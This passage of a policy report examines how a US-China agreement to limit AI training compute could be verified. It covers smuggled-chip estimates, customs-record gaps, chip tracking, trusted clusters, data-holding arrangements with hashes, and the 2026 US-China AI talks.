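This assumes 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that Epoch AI, like ChinaTalk, defines an H100-equivalent by the H100's speed with 8-bit numbers, which is about twice its speed with 16-bit numbers. The last column of the table uses the 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation, as in the Abilene example.

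| Smuggled chips (H100-equivalents) | 16-bit, 30% utilisation | 8-bit, 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low) | 7.5 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^27 |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.7 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^27 |
| 1.6 million (high) | 4.1 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^28 |

Even the smallest figure is more than seven times the threshold, and more than the compute used to train Grok 4. But these are upper limits, because they assume every smuggled chip is used for one training run. The chips have many owners. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. At that size, it would take at least 130 orders to collect 39,000 chips.

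A few large diversions would be more useful to a cheat. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, one Singaporean company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 would have as much computing power as about 111,000 H100s, nearly three times the number needed. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them reached China.

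China could declare the smuggled chips, since selling them is not illegal there, but the United States could not tell whether the declaration was complete. If China declared 500,000 chips when the true total was a million, both figures would be well within the estimated range. The Chinese government may not know the true total either. It would also have little reason to help the United States trace the smuggling routes, so an agreement might need an amnesty for chips already in the country.

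Customs records offer a partial check, because two governments record the same shipment separately. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the price per chip in the largest alleged diversion, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The mismatch is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, and a smuggler who bribed or deceived officials in both countries would leave no mismatch.

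Ordinary accounting mistakes can distort an estimate as much as smuggling can. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an April 2026 correction that removed about a million H100-equivalents from its estimate of the world total, because Epoch had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from another category. The correction was larger than the median estimate of all the compute smuggled to China, though only about 5% of the world total.

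American inspectors would also have to count chips made in China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But for every ten million H100-equivalents Nvidia produces, 4% is 400,000, enough for ten runs at the threshold. China would have a similar problem checking the United States, because the American stock is much larger and a small undeclared share of it could support a very large run.

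Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, and inspectors could follow each one from there until its owner destroyed it. This works much better for new chips than for the millions already sold. The untracked share should shrink as new chips outnumber old ones, perhaps fairly quickly, since Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. But smuggled chips do not disappear, and more efficient algorithms would let a cheat do more with them each year.

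### Secrets and what inspectors need to see

The *War on the Rocks* essay discussed earlier argues that better monitoring also exposes more secrets. A state may therefore refuse inspections even if it intends to comply. Scher and Thiergart accept that model weights and code could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

The main technical response is a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and runs the machines, so it knows the results are genuine. The host controls the building and supervises the verifier's staff. The host's models and code go in, and the host lets only the result of each check out. A thousand pass-or-fail results contain at most 125 bytes of information, while a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes, so the results could not be used to steal the model.

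The sensors and taps pose a separate risk, since they could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, published design. The host could scan the devices, take some apart at random, and keep them off the internet.

These replies are sound in principle, but most depend on equipment that does not yet exist or that nobody has tested against a determined state. Until such equipment exists and has been tested, a government that wants stronger evidence has to ask for more access. Bandwidth limits are the main exception, because they need no access to code. They can show that chips are not being used for large-scale training, but declared training runs would still need closer monitoring.

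### Four ways to hold the data

Baker and colleagues leave open which organisation should do the verifying. The two governments could choose among at least four arrangements.

Each state could keep its own records and rely on its own intelligence to check the other's. This needs no new institution. Baker and colleagues point out that a third country could benefit too, since it might trust the United States and China to watch each other closely. ChinaTalk hopes that the American government already keeps a credible secret estimate of China's compute. But two secret estimates can differ as widely as the troop counts in Vienna did, and neither side could explain its figure without revealing its sources.

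A joint commission, like the one under New START, would give both governments the same declarations and a place to raise questions about them. It would also be the natural body to vet monitoring devices and run a trusted cluster, since both jobs require the governments to work together. Neither verification paper mentions such a commission, though much of the equipment they describe would need something like it. The commission could not settle a dispute unless both governments agreed, and it would have no authority over chips in Malaysia or Singapore.

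An international agency could cover those countries. Haydn Belfield has proposed one for AI modelled on the IAEA, and several of Scher and Thiergart's methods rely on an international authority to keep the registry or renew chips' operating licences. A letter from scientists in October 2026 concerns containing AI systems and handling incidents, not counting compute, so it supports this idea less than it may seem to. An agency with everyone's records would attract spies. If it could also switch off chips through their licences, it would have great power over the countries it inspected, which is why Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

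Under the fourth arrangement, each side keeps its data sealed and opens a part only when the other challenges it. Scher and Thiergart suggest something close to this for records of training runs, which would stay encrypted except inside a trusted data centre. Cryptographic hashes could stop the host from rewriting the records. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The host would hand over the hashes on the first day and keep the files. If the verifier challenged a site, the host would open that site's file, and the verifier would recalculate the hash to check that it matched.

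Before hashing each file, the host would have to add a long random string to it. Otherwise, the verifier could calculate the hash for every plausible number of chips until one matched. The hash shows only that the file has not changed since the first day. A false declaration would therefore pass, and a site that the host never listed would have no file to open. The parties would also need to agree on how many challenges each may make, the kind of question that divided Kennedy's and Khrushchev's negotiators.

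The arrangements can be combined, because the data differ in sensitivity. Baker and colleagues consider records of who owns chips much less sensitive than records of how the chips are used. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The two countries could therefore exchange lists of chips and sites openly and seal the records of individual runs. That would protect trade secrets without making it harder to search for missing chips.

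### What the two governments are discussing

The United States and China have announced nothing close to an agreement to limit compute. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's foreign ministry said the two sides would also discuss the risks and benefits of AI, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

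The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first round of talks in September. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round would be on 27 November. Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Such an exchange could eventually help them agree on capability tests, but neither side would learn from it how many chips the other has.

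After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

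Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which makes an international agency unlikely while he is president. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Those restrictions give Chinese companies another reason to hide what they have.

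Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the talks to produce a way to report incidents rather than comprehensive rules. One of them, Paul Triolo, points out that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Both would also need reporting requirements for compute. Trump revoked the federal reporting duty in January 2025, so the US government would probably need a new one before it could declare its companies' training runs to China. Chris McGuire, a former US official whom VOA also cites, thinks even an incident channel may be close to the most that relations currently allow.
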